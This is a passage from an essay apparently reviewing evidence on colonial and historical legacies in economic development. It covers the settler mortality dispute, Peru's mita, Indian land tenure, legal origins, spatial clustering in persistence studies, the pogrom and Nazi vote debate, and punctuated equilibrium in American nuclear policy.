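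Three rates from French campaigns in western Mali, for example, were used for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda. The highest was 2,940 deaths per 1,000 soldiers a year. A yellow fever epidemic had killed 49% of an expedition in two months, and this share was multiplied by six to give an annual rate. The rate can exceed 1,000 because the calculation assumes that the army replaces everyone who dies. The rates for 16 Latin American countries were based on 19 deaths among bishops and scaled up by a factor of 4.25 to match the mortality of French soldiers in Mexico. Hong Kong's rate of 14.9 came from a British force fighting near Beijing, although soldiers stationed in Hong Kong itself in the 1840s died at a rate of 285.

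Albouy also objected to mixing death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who caught more diseases because they had worse water, food and shelter. The data set had barracks rates for the United States and Canada, but for many poorer countries it had campaign rates or peak death rates among African labourers whom colonial authorities had moved by force. These errors raised measured mortality in the places that later had low incomes and insecure property, which made the theory look stronger, whereas random errors would have made it look weaker than it was.

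Dropping the 36 borrowed mortality rates barely changed the basic link between mortality and institutions, from −0.61 to −0.59, but the link weakened once Albouy adjusted for geography. When he excluded the borrowed rates and adjusted for campaign and labourer rates, the link weakened to −0.35 and was no longer statistically significant, even without the geographic controls. The estimated effect of institutions on income is a ratio with this link as its denominator, so if the link could be zero, the ratio could be any size. Most of Albouy's confidence intervals for that effect were infinite in at least one direction.

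Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied under the same title (2012) that it was unreasonable to discard more than half the countries when life insurers, naval surgeons and army doctors had left other evidence about them. When they replaced the bishops' figures with death rates from British naval stations and with insurance premiums, their basic results held. They also disputed how Albouy had separated campaign rates from peacetime ones. For instance, he had coded New Zealand's rate as peacetime, although British troops were fighting the Maori at the time.

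Their most effective point concerned Gambia, which had a death rate of 1,470 per 1,000 but a surprisingly good score for property rights, despite coups in 1981 and 1994. Removing Gambia from Albouy's sample of 28 countries strengthened the link between mortality and property rights from −0.59 to −0.74. Capping every death rate at 250 per 1,000, the average that a leading army statistician of the time had estimated for West Africa, strengthened it to −0.95.

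The cap has a sensible rationale, since few people would settle somewhere that killed a quarter of newcomers in a year, and higher rates could hardly deter many more. The results were similar with caps of 150 or 350. But the cap of 250 affects only 13 countries, all African, and treats them as equally deadly. Albouy called it an ad hoc adjustment that removes much of the variation within Africa and puts more weight on doubtful differences elsewhere, such as between Argentina and the United States. The capped results held up in the full sample when Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for differences between continents, but they acknowledged that capping did not fully restore the results in Albouy's smallest sample with his campaign adjustment.

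Both sides agree that West Africa was far deadlier for Europeans than North America, and that the two regions ended up with very different institutions. The historical sources support that broad contrast much better than they support an estimate of 0.94.

### Rules or schooling

Even accurate data on settler mortality would not show what the settlers brought with them. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) suggested that settlers mainly brought education. They arrived with skills and built schools, and settler mortality predicts present-day schooling as well as it predicts institutions. When the researchers used historical instruments to estimate the effects of schooling and limits on the executive together, only schooling was associated with higher income.

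They also doubted that the expropriation score measures institutions at all, because it records how a government behaves, not the constraints on it. A dictator who finds it useful to respect property can earn a high score even if no rule restrains him, and his successor could quickly reverse the policy. A high score over ten years may therefore reflect one ruler's choices and be weak evidence of a lasting institution.

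In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Johnson attributes the divergence between the two Koreas to institutions. South Korea's income per person rose from less than 10% of the American level in 1960 to over 70% today, while most North Koreans remained very poor. But he says South Korea has had a robust democracy only since the 1980s. Glaeser and colleagues had used the same comparison to argue that growth can begin under a dictator who chooses good policies, with better political institutions following later. Johnson could answer that South Korea protected private enterprise long before it became democratic. That answer makes economic rules more important than elections, and it doesn't explain how secure those rules were while one man could change them.

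Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson later tried to separate the effects of institutions and education in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014). They used early Protestant missions, which founded many schools, as an instrument for education. The estimated effect of schooling shrank to roughly what studies of individual earnings would suggest, and the effect of institutions remained. But they still used settler mortality as the instrument for institutions, so anyone persuaded by Albouy's criticism of the mortality data had little reason to accept the results.

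If schooling was the main channel, the colonial legacy that persisted was a population's education and the habit of providing it. A country could then overcome that legacy by building schools, without first constraining its rulers.

### What 352 experts made of it

Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, asked researchers which side they found more convincing in the dispute over the death rates. They invited 3,022 people, mostly scholars who had cited one of the three papers, plus a few reached through professional mailing lists. In April and May 2024, 352 completed the survey. Respondents read short summaries of the papers, then rated their position from −10 (full agreement with Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson) to +10 (full agreement with Albouy).

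About 38% leaned towards the original authors, 51% leaned towards Albouy and 11% were neutral. The average was 0.76, slightly on Albouy's side, but answers were spread across the whole scale. Agreement was very high on the claim that institutions matter for development, but much lower on the claim that settler mortality had shaped them.

Only about one in ten of those invited by name took part, and critics of the original paper may have been more eager to respond. Respondents also knew that paper much better than the comment or the reply. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts disagree than that most of them side with Albouy. In October 2024, five months after the survey closed, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics, and the presentation speech described their evidence for a causal effect as "solid". Buchner and colleagues found no consensus on that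 point among researchers who use the evidence in their own work.

### Forced labour for the Peruvian mines

One response to such disputes is to use detailed local data instead of comparing countries. Nunn's review, *The Importance of History for Economic Development*, describes a shift towards such data and towards asking why history matters as well as whether it does. Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) is a leading example.

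The mita was a labour draft that Spain ran in what are now Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Only communities on one side of a boundary owed this labour, so Dell could use a regression discontinuity to compare the two sides.

The Spanish drew the boundary to take in communities close to the mines and highlanders, whom they thought better able to work at altitude. In places the boundary therefore follows the edge of the Andes, and a comparison there would mix the effects of the mita with those of the mountains. So Dell used only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up were similar on both sides. Taxes that Spain had levied just before the mita began were also similar, which suggests that the two sides had been about equally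 prosperous.

Melissa Dell compared districts within 100, 75 and 50 km of the boundary of the mita, Spain's forced labor draft for mines in Peru and Bolivia. Around 2001, nearly two centuries after the draft ended, household consumption was about 25% lower in former mita districts than in those outside the boundary, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher.

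Dell explains the mita's lasting effects by land ownership. Spanish officials discouraged large estates, called haciendas, inside the mita area because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Haciendas spread outside the area, and Dell found more of them there in both 1689 and 1940. After the draft ended, the communities inside the old boundary held land in common without secure legal title, and many lost it to seizures and violence. Landowners outside had more secure titles and enough influence to get roads built to their estates. Peru broke up the haciendas in a land reform that began in 1969, but the roads remained. Former mita districts still have poorer road connections, and more of their people farm only to feed themselves.

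This account is more convincing than a simple comparison of 1573 with 2001 because records from the intervening years show the two sides diverging in ways that could make one of them poorer. Schooling fits the account less well, because mita districts had lower literacy in 1876 and fewer years of schooling in 1940, but the evidence of an educational gap today is weak. Differences in education may have helped the effect persist only for a time.

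Many people also fled their communities to escape the draft. If the healthiest or most enterprising left, the two sides of the boundary would differ in their families as well as their histories. Dell checked whether recent migration affected her estimates by removing the best-off part of the sample on the non-mita side, and they barely changed, but nobody can run the same check for the 17th century.

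Many haciendas also relied on coerced labour. Dell's result therefore estimates how much worse the mita was than rule by large landowners, and it could understate the damage compared with a region of free farmers with secure title. It also complicates the common view that concentrated land ownership held Latin America back, because in southern Peru the realistic alternative to a powerful landlord was often a community that nobody powerful had any reason to protect.

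### Landlords and cultivators in British India

In India, landlords are associated with the opposite result. Britain taxed agricultural land throughout the territories it governed there, but who was responsible for paying varied. In Bengal and several other regions, a landlord collected rent from the cultivators, paid a share to the government and held the property rights. In much of southern and western India, the government taxed each cultivator directly. In parts of the north, a village body was jointly responsible for the tax.

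Banerjee and Iyer (2005), in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, compared 166 districts that Britain had ruled directly, using agricultural data from 1956 to 1987. Wheat yields averaged 23% higher in the non-landlord districts. After adjusting for soil, climate and the length of British rule, they estimated that total crop yields were about 16% higher in a district with no landlord control than in one entirely under landlords. Non-landlord districts also had more irrigation and used more fertiliser.

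Banerjee and Iyer used the date of conquest to address the possibility that British officials gave landlords control where farming was already poor. Between about 1820 and 1856, influential administrators favoured dealing directly with cultivators, and most territory Britain acquired in those years got a non-landlord system. After the rebellion of 1857, the government came to see landlords as useful allies and favoured them again. A district's chance of having landlords therefore depended partly on when Britain happened to annex it. Estimates based on these dates were larger than the simple estimates, although districts annexed in the same years could share other features.

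Most of the gap in yields between landlord and non-landlord districts opened more than a decade after Indian states abolished the landlords' revenue rights in the early 1950s. Yields differed little in the first years of the data. The gap widened after 1965, when the government began to promote high-yielding seeds, fertiliser and irrigation in what became known as the Green Revolution. Farmers in non-landlord districts took up the new methods faster.

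Landlord rule no longer existed in 1970, so it could not have held back farmers directly. Banerjee and Iyer thought politics was the most likely link. In their account, landlord rule had left behind unequal landholdings and bitter relations between classes, so politicians in those areas concentrated on redistributing land, while politicians elsewhere competed to provide canals, schools and credit. States with a landlord past did pass more land reform laws and spend less on development, but the comparison covers only a handful of states, which differed in many other ways.

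If the explanation for this pattern is right, the old tenure system left a difference that had little effect on yields until new technology made public investment much more valuable. This is hard to call persistence in the ordinary sense. A study that ended in 1960 could have concluded that landlord rule had no lasting effect on yields.

The result also depends on how historians classify the Central Provinces, where tenancy laws had given many cultivators strong rights even though landlords formally collected the revenue. Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen (2013), in *On the Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India*, reclassified the area and found no support for a lasting effect on farm investment or productivity. The formal name of a tenure system was evidently a poor guide to who controlled the land.

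### Common law, civil law and investors

The mita and the landlords' revenue rights are gone, but most former colonies still use legal systems descended from European ones. English common law relies heavily on judges, whose decisions bind later courts. Civil law relies more on comprehensive codes enacted by a legislature. It has French, German and Scandinavian branches. Napoleon's armies carried the French code across much of Europe, and France, Spain and Portugal took versions of civil law to their colonies. Britain took common law to most of its colonies.

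In *Law and Finance*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Vishny (1998) proposed that a country's inherited legal system affects how well it protects investors. They scored 49 countries on shareholders' rights against company directors, from zero to six, and on creditors' rights, from zero to four. For example, a country earned one point if shareholders could vote by post and another if holders of no more than 10% of the shares could call a special meeting.

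| Legal tradition | Shareholder rights (0–6) | Creditor rights (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | 4.00 | 3.11 |
| French civil law | 2.33 | 1.58 |
| German civil law | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Scandinavian civil law | 3.00 | 2.00 |

People who fear that directors will cheat them should be reluctant to buy small stakes in companies. Consistent with this, La Porta and colleagues found that a few large shareholders owned more of each company where shareholders had weak legal protection. In a companion study, they counted about 35 listed domestic companies per million people in common-law countries and ten in French civil-law countries. Later work by members of the group linked common law to lighter regulation of new businesses and employment, less government ownership of banks and more independent judges.

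One proposed reason is that common-law judges can respond to new forms of cheating. Suppose a director sells a company building to his brother at half its value. A common-law judge can rule that he broke a general duty of loyalty, even if no statute covers sales to relatives. A judge who applies a code more literally may need a specific provision. Real systems are less distinct than this example suggests, since common-law countries have long company statutes and civil-law judges also interpret general principles. Most items in the shareholder score are rules any legislature could adopt, so the score is a poor test of whether judges' freedom explains the difference.

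La Porta and colleagues treated legal tradition as a cause partly because most countries had not chosen it. A colony received its coloniser's law regardless of the size of its stock market. This rules out the possibility that large stock markets led those countries to adopt common law, but it does not separate the law's effects from those of everything else the coloniser brought.

### Testing the legal-origins thesis

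In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), Spamann checked the shareholder scores against the statutes with the help of local lawyers. He corrected the scores of 33 of the 46 countries he examined, and the corrected scores correlated with the originals at only 0.53. With the corrected scores, common-law countries no longer showed significantly better shareholder protection, and better scores no longer predicted larger stock markets.

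This removed much of the original evidence, but other evidence already supported the thesis. For *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2008), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues had asked law firms in 72 countries how their country's law would treat the same hypothetical transaction, in which a controlling shareholder enriches himself at the company's expense. Common-law countries again gave investors more protection. The newer measure is probably better, because a shared hypothetical case is easier to score consistently than a list of statutory rules. But it covers a narrower question and measures the law at a single date.

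Comparing countries at a single date is a particular problem here because legal traditions change slowly, while financial markets can change quickly. *The Great Reversals* (Rajan and Zingales, 2003) compares stock markets across the 20th century. In 1913 the shares listed in France were worth 78% of its annual output, twice the American figure of 39%. By 1980 France's share had fallen to 9%, while that of the United States was 46%. By 1999 France had reached 117% and the United States 152%. France had civil law throughout, so its legal tradition cannot by itself explain why its stock market shrank by almost nine-tenths relative to output and then grew thirteenfold.

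Rajan and Zingales attributed the reversal to the interests of established firms and banks. Open financial markets help new competitors raise money, so incumbents prefer to restrict them. Incumbents gain less from these restrictions when foreign goods and capital can enter anyway, as they could before 1914 and again by the 1990s. In between, governments closed their borders to trade and capital, and incumbents got the restrictions.

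Defenders of the thesis reply that a legal tradition is always present but matters most when governments have to respond to a crisis. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008), in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, described a legal tradition as a style of dealing with social problems. Faced with depression and war, civil-law countries turned more readily to state control, while common-law countries tried to support private markets. This resembles Banerjee and Iyer's account of India, where an inherited difference also had little visible effect until circumstances changed. But this version of the thesis is harder to refute than the original, because it is compatible with either a large or a small gap between legal traditions at any date.

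The remaining problem is to separate the effects of the law from those of the coloniser. *Legal Origin or Colonial History?* (Klerman and colleagues, 2011) used the few countries whose legal system did not match their coloniser's. Britain usually let colonies that it captured from other European powers keep much of their existing law, so Mauritius retained French civil law under British rule, and South Africa and Sri Lanka kept a Roman-Dutch system. If common law itself promotes growth, these countries should have grown more slowly than other former British colonies. Klerman and colleagues found strong evidence that differences in economic growth came from other aspects of colonial rule, such as education policy, and not from the legal system. The evidence for other outcomes was mixed. With so few mismatched countries, one or two unusual histories could affect the result.

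In 2001, Acemoglu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about growth. Adjusting for legal origin barely changed their estimates, and the link between settler mortality, institutions and income was about as strong among 25 former British colonies as in the full sample. From these results, which rely on the disputed death rates, they concluded that British colonies seemed to perform better largely because Britain had colonised places where Europeans could settle.

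Acemoglu and Johnson's *Unbundling Institutions* (2005) separated rules that protect people from the government from rules that help them enforce contracts with each other. Legal tradition mainly affects the contracting rules, which appeared to matter only for the form that finance takes. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest this is because people can work around weak contract law by changing the terms of their deals, but can do little to protect themselves from a government that seizes property. A country's legal inheritance could therefore influence whether its firms sell shares or borrow from banks, but have little effect on how rich the country is.

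### Whether form, function or effect persisted

Only the legal traditions in this section clearly kept their form, yet their apparent effects on finance rose and fell within a century. The Peruvian and Indian institutions lost both form and function, and their claimed effects are visible only in what came after them. The table applies the distinction to each study's findings and takes disputed results at face value.

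| Study | Form | Function | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, on colonial states | Ended at independence | Persisted in part, as extraction or protection of property | Persisted in income |
| Glaeser and colleagues, on settlers | Not the main concern | Persisted in part, through schooling | Persisted in income |
| Dell, on the mita | Ended in 1812 | Ended with the draft | Persisted in consumption and child growth |
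| Banerjee and Iyer, on landlord tenure | Ended in the early 1950s | Ended with the landlords' revenue rights | Appeared in yields mostly after 1965 |
| La Porta and colleagues, on legal traditions | Persisted | Persisted, as different levels of investor protection | Persisted in ownership and stock markets |
| Spamann, on shareholder rights | Persisted | No reliable difference between traditions | No reliable link to stock markets |
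| Rajan and Zingales, on stock markets | Persisted | Not measured separately | Varied widely while the legal tradition stayed the same |
| Klerman and colleagues, on colonisers | Persisted | Not the main concern | Persisted in growth, but mainly from colonial rule and not from law |

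## Whether the evidence for persistence over centuries holds up

Most studies of colonial and imperial legacies compare places and count each one as a separate piece of evidence. But neighbouring places tend to be alike, because they share soil, weather and trade routes, and people move between them. Ten villages in one valley therefore provide less evidence about a country than ten villages spread across different valleys. A researcher who ignores this will think her result is more certain than it is. Economists disagree about how many findings of persistence would hold up if this were properly corrected for.

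### How two unrelated maps can match

Broad trends are one source of false matches. Many things in Italy change from north to south, so two variables mapped across the country will often correlate even if neither influenced the other. Clustering is another. If high values of a historical variable and of a modern one each occur in a few large patches, some of the patches will overlap by chance. Each overlap may contain dozens of towns, which look like dozens of separate confirmations.

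Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, measured how often two unrelated variables appear to be related only because nearby places have similar values. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two numbers, one for a historical event and one for a modern outcome. The two sets of numbers were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values, as they often do in real data. Conley and Kelly then calculated the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If the towns were independent observations, the t-statistic would fall beyond 2 in either direction only about 5% of the time by chance, and beyond 4 almost never.

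The t-statistic went beyond 2 in 38% of the simulations, 3 in 21% and 4 in 8%. The true threshold for significance at the 5% level was 4.4. Clustering made the variance of the average across towns about 20 times as large, so the 250 towns gave only as much information about an average as about 12 independent towns would.

Persistence studies often report t-statistics of 4 or 5. The simulation shows that clustering can produce values this high without a real effect, even when a researcher runs only one regression. The results had seemed very secure because a researcher who tried many regressions and published the best might get just past 2 without a real effect, but could hardly reach 5.

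### Tests on 30 published studies

Conley and Kelly took one leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies in prominent journals. They first added simple controls for broad trends, such as world region and distance from the equator in global studies, and longitude and latitude in regional ones. Ten of the 30 regressions then showed no statistically significant effect, even with the original standard errors.

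Conley and Kelly also ran a placebo test, using artificial histories that were as clustered as the real one but had no connection to the outcome. The usual version of the test reassigns treatments at random, for example by giving Sweden's history to Argentina, which would destroy the clustering that causes the problem. If a study's standard errors are right, about 5% of the artificial histories should appear significant at the 5% level. In 21 of the 24 studies where they could run the test, more than 10% did. In a study of Jesuit missions and literacy in South America, nearly 60% appeared significant.

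Their procedure first fits a flexible surface to the map to remove broad patterns. It then divides the map into a few large regions, usually four, and calculates the standard error as if only whole regions were independent. Smaller groups, such as districts, would not solve the problem because adjacent districts are alike too. With so few regions, a result needs a t-statistic of about 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level.

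Only two of the 30 studies passed at that level. One linked the Spanish Inquisition to present-day income, and the other linked folklore to trust. Two more passed at the 10% level. The table shows p-values for some of the 30 studies. A p-value is the chance of finding a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if there were none.

| Historical cause and later outcome | Original regression | With simple trend controls | With the full procedure |
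|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality and property rights | under 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| The Peruvian mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Common law and creditor rights | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| African slave trades and income | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| The Spanish Inquisition and income | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

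Conley and Kelly argue that the data are often too clustered to show how large the other effects are, so the legacies of history could be as powerful as economists have argued or as trivial as most historians suspect.

The full procedure could also miss real effects. Four regions contain little information, so only a very strong and consistent relationship will pass. Controls for trends can remove part of what a study is trying to measure. In the settler mortality study, for example, the contrast between West Africa and North America is part of the evidence, and adjusting for region discards it. However, other differences between the two regions could produce the same pattern, and a sample of 64 countries has too few comparisons within regions to separate the explanations.

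Conley and Kelly also estimated the effects separately in each large region. In 18 of 27 studies, at least one region had an effect in the opposite direction from the overall result. Some reversals would happen by chance in small samples, and these regressions left out the studies' other controls. But a cause that supposedly worked the same way everywhere should not change direction so often.

### Other ways to correct for clustering

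*Understanding Persistence*, an earlier paper by Kelly, gives reasons for doubt that do not depend on the four-region method. It applied three basic checks for trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. The economist Hans-Joachim Voth, whose work is among the 30 studies, strongly disputed Kelly's first version of this criticism in 2021.

Researchers who correct for clustering most often use Conley's 1999 method, which allows for correlation between places up to a chosen distance. In *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors*, Lehner (2026) found that standard errors are too small when this distance is too short or too long, although many had assumed that a longer distance was always safer. He proposes using the distance at which the part of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained stops being correlated between places. In simulations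 based on the map of the United States, this kept the false positive rate close to 5%.

Other recent methods avoid choosing a distance. DellaVigna and colleagues (2025), for example, use many outcomes from the same places to estimate how closely the places are related. Applying these methods to the same 30 studies would show how much of Conley and Kelly's result comes from their demanding procedure rather than from the data.

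### The centuries in between

A study that relates a labour draft begun in 1573 to incomes in 2001 can leave out everything that happened between those dates. Gareth Austin, a historian of Africa, called this the "compression of history" in a 2008 critique of Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson. Leticia Arroyo Abad and Noel Maurer objected in 2021 that persistence studies also misuse historical sources and are vague about how an effect lasted.

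Studies that skip the period between a historical cause and its present-day outcome can overstate the effect. Suppose a historical accident gave one country a three-point lead over its neighbour in institutional quality in 1900. The country used that lead to build schools and firms and is now 30% richer than its neighbour, although its institutional lead has shrunk to one point. A study that looks only at present-day institutions would conclude that each point raises income by 30%, when the three-point lead produced the gap and each point raised income by about 10%. The economists Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp allowed for this problem in 2021, and their estimate of the long-run effect of colonial institutions was two-thirds lower than the original estimate.

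Evidence from the intervening years can also contradict a claim of continuity. Arroyo Abad and Maurer used population as a proxy for development and found that the mita's effect on it had faded by the late 17th century. If population is a good proxy, the gap in living standards that Dell found around 2001 must have reopened later, perhaps for other reasons.

### Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote

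The dispute over anti-Semitism in Germany shows how much can depend on historical context. When the Black Death reached Germany in the 1340s, many people blamed Jews for it, and some towns massacred their Jewish communities while others did not. Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) uses these pogroms to measure medieval anti-Semitism and tests whether the same towns were more anti-Semitic about 600 years later.

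German towns that had a medieval pogrom seemed to be more antisemitic centuries later. In the 1928 election, the Nazi vote was 1.4 percentage points higher in these towns than in otherwise similar towns without one. In the raw data, attackers damaged or destroyed synagogues in November 1938 in 94% of the towns with a medieval pogrom and 79% of those without. Towns with a medieval pogrom also deported more of their Jews, and their residents sent more letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

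Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, argue that the result for the 1928 vote depends on a few unusual towns. Sixteen towns had a far higher Nazi vote than the regression predicted, and 14 of them were in Bavaria. When they estimated the effect on the median instead of the average, which reduces the influence of extreme cases, the effect fell to 0.3 points and was no longer significant.

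In their *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, which addresses a 2023 draft, Voigtländer and Voth accuse their critics of searching for specifications in which the results disappear. They show that the estimates for deportations, letters and synagogue attacks hold up when Bavaria is excluded, but the estimate for the Nazi vote falls by half, to 0.7 points, and is no longer statistically significant. They fairly point out that this fall could be due to chance, but the evidence of an effect on voting outside Bavaria is still weak.

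Guinnane and Hoffman also question whether a pogrom is a good measure of popular hatred. In Regensburg, the mayor, council and leading citizens had promised to protect the Jews in return for taxes, and they stopped an attack. In Strasbourg, the massacre took place only after opponents had removed the city leaders who were trying to keep a similar promise. Whether a town had a pogrom therefore depended partly on whether its authorities were united.

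In their account, the link between pogroms and Nazi votes may be a coincidence. Political authority in the Bavarian region was badly divided in the 1340s, and the Nazi party was unusually well organised there in the 1920s because Hitler had started his career in Munich. But pogroms were no more common in Bavaria than elsewhere, so a high Nazi vote across the whole state could not create the correlation, and any coincidence must come from differences within Bavaria. It may come from Franconia, which had both divided medieval rule and an especially active Nazi organisation, and contained ten of the 14 unusual Bavarian towns.

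A test with a different party casts further doubt on the measure. In 1924 the towns with medieval pogroms also gave about 1.1 points more of their vote to the DDP, a liberal party with strong Jewish support. Lasting hatred of Jews should not have had that effect. (This gap also shrinks and loses significance in the regression for the median.)

The synagogue attacks are harder to dismiss as evidence of persistence. Guinnane and Hoffman argue that the government and the Nazi party organised them, so they did not reflect local opinion. That could explain why attacks happened almost everywhere, but not why they were more common in towns with a medieval pogrom.

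The economic historian Joseph Francis has since used large language models to recode the sources on the pogroms, and argues that the original results depend on doubtful choices. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, reply that his recoding changes only about 8% of the entries and contains many errors. They report that most of their results remain significant with his data, especially when they compare nearby towns with and without a pogrom.

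Comparing nearby towns reduces the problem of broad trends, and this study did better than most in Conley and Kelly's tests. Its main weaknesses are historical. A massacre in 1349 may have reflected the hatred of townspeople or the weakness of their rulers, and better standard errors cannot help distinguish between these explanations.

A related study, *Bowling for Fascism*, has more serious problems with its sources. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth argued in it that the Nazi party recruited more members in cities with more clubs. They counted clubs using city directories from the 1920s and treated the differences between cities as a legacy of the 19th century. Guinnane and Hoffman found that the directories were incomplete and probably left out many workers' clubs, whose members were unlikely to join the Nazis. The data set gives Essen, an industrial city of 630,000 people, only 13 clubs.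 It also leaves out Berlin and more than half of the cities that the researchers could have studied, although Guinnane and Hoffman located directories for most of the missing cities.

### A replication of seven studies

In his review *Persistence*, Jaime Sevilla reached a more favourable conclusion. He replicated results from seven studies, including the one on pogroms, and asked whether each had found a reliable correlation, shown that it was causal and identified how the effect persisted. He set a stricter significance threshold for studies that tested more outcomes, because testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance.

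Sevilla judged that the seven studies together provide moderate evidence of long-run causal effects. He measured effects in standard deviations so that different outcomes could be compared. On average, a difference of one standard deviation in the historical cause went with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. Among results from natural experiments, which are better evidence of causation, the average was only 0.11. Both averages are rough, and the first is probably too high because Sevilla chose the results that had best withstood his criticism.

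A study by Schulz and colleagues (2019) linked long exposure to the medieval Western Church with individualism today. The link also appeared among people in Europe whose parents had immigrated from different countries. Because these people live in the same places, their present-day surroundings are less likely to explain the differences between them. But the comparison cannot show that the Church caused those differences or that parents passed them on through upbringing.

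Sevilla also found Nunn and Wantchekon's study of the African slave trades fairly persuasive. It found less trust among people whose ancestors had been more exposed to the trades. Here too, many people had moved away from their ancestral homes, so the researchers could partly separate the influence of ancestry from that of place. But the effect disappeared when Sevilla removed respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, who made up about a quarter of the sample.

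Both studies did badly in Conley and Kelly's tests, with p-values of 0.28 and 0.58. Conley and Kelly tested only one regression from each study and did not test the comparison of immigrants' children. For the slave trades study, they also added controls for three areas of western Nigeria. The contrast with Sevilla's verdict still matters because he checked for leftover clustering but did not fully correct for it.

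The seven studies could not show whether historical effects fade. Sevilla found no relationship between the size of an effect and the time that had passed, but only a strong relationship would be detectable in seven such different cases. In the pogrom study, which includes a check from the intervening years, medieval pogroms were only very weakly correlated with anti-Jewish riots in the early 19th century. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that a hostile culture may surface only when conditions are right. This is possible, but it makes the claim of continuity harder to test.

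### Why the published record may overstate persistence

A journal is more likely to publish a study that finds the effects of a medieval event than one that finds none. This publication bias resembles the survivorship bias in early counts of government agencies, and it is worse when standard errors are too small. Suppose researchers test 100 possible legacies, of which 20 are real, and detect 16 of the real ones. If 5% of the other 80 appear significant by chance, journals will receive 16 true findings and four false ones. If 38% do, as in Conley and Kelly's simulation, the number of false findings rises to about 30.

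Publication bias also exaggerates effects that are real. In a small sample, a modest effect reaches significance only if chance makes it look large. Sevilla estimated that a study like Nunn's on the slave trades and income, which covers 52 African countries, would overstate the effect about threefold on average. He put the figure at about ninefold for a study linking historical plough use to women's employment today. Both estimates depend on his guesses about the true effects, which he based on loosely related research.

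### When traditions fade

Researchers also tend to study places where a legacy seems visible, which leaves open why other legacies disappear. Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn address this question in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), arguing that tradition is useful when the world stays much the same. A farmer can safely copy her grandparents' methods if each generation faces the same climate, but if the climate keeps shifting, those methods may fail and she does better to work out her own. Societies with a stable past should therefore value tradition more.

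Giuliano and Nunn found that people whose ancestors lived where the climate varied more from one generation to the next put less weight on tradition, and that their customs were less likely to persist. The comparison of immigrants' children gave a similar result.

The comparison between countries is fragile. Conley and Kelly tested the link between climate and the importance of tradition in 72 countries. The p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.28 with simple trend controls but was 0.07 with their full procedure, making this one of the two results significant only at the 10% level. If Giuliano and Nunn are right, the average effect across many historical events is a poor guide to the effect of any particular event, because the same custom could last for centuries in a stable environment and disappear within a few generations in a changeable one.

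## Long stability and sudden change in public policy

Increasing returns and veto points help explain why a policy stays the same for decades, but not why it might then change completely within a few years. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain both in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe long stability broken by rare, large changes.

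### How a policy loses its protection

Baumgartner and Jones's explanation starts from limited attention. A government has thousands of policies, but its leaders can consider only a few at a time. They leave the rest to small circles of specialists, such as agency officials, members of the relevant committee and the industry concerned. When one circle controls the decisions on an issue, supported by a favourable public image that combines facts with emotional associations, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. While outsiders think an issue is technical, dull or already solved, they stay away, and the specialists make only small adjustments.

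The monopoly becomes vulnerable when critics persuade people to see the issue differently. If the specialists ignore them, the critics can go to another venue (an institution with the power to decide, such as a court or a state government). New participants attract press coverage, which attracts more participants, and policy may then change quickly. A crisis can start this process, as in the critical junctures that historians study, but so can a series of minor events. Attention then falls, as Freitas-Groff found it does after referendums, and few people think about the new rules.

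### American nuclear power

Nuclear power began with a very favourable image. In December 1945 the physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee that atomic power "can cure as well as kill", according to an official history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A decade later, Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter" (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*).

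The policy monopoly formed early. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and from 1947 a joint committee of both houses dominated the nuclear programme in close cooperation with the commission. The two bodies made many of the basic decisions behind closed doors, according to *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (1982), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

The image began to change in the late 1960s, when environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists questioned whether reactors were safe. They found new venues in public hearings on reactor licences, in other congressional committees, and in the courts, to which a 1969 environmental law gave them greater access. By the 1970s, negative articles about nuclear power were beginning to outnumber positive ones (Cairney 2011, *Punctuated Equilibrium*).

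Policy changed over the same years. In *Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) found that new regulatory requirements multiplied from about 1970 and that licences began to take longer to obtain. Liberal states were more likely to intervene in licensing cases, and the extent of a state's intervention was related to how long a licence took. In October 1974 a new law abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress ended the joint committee in 1977, and nobody has since formally proposed a nuclear successor, according to the political scientist Roger Pielke.

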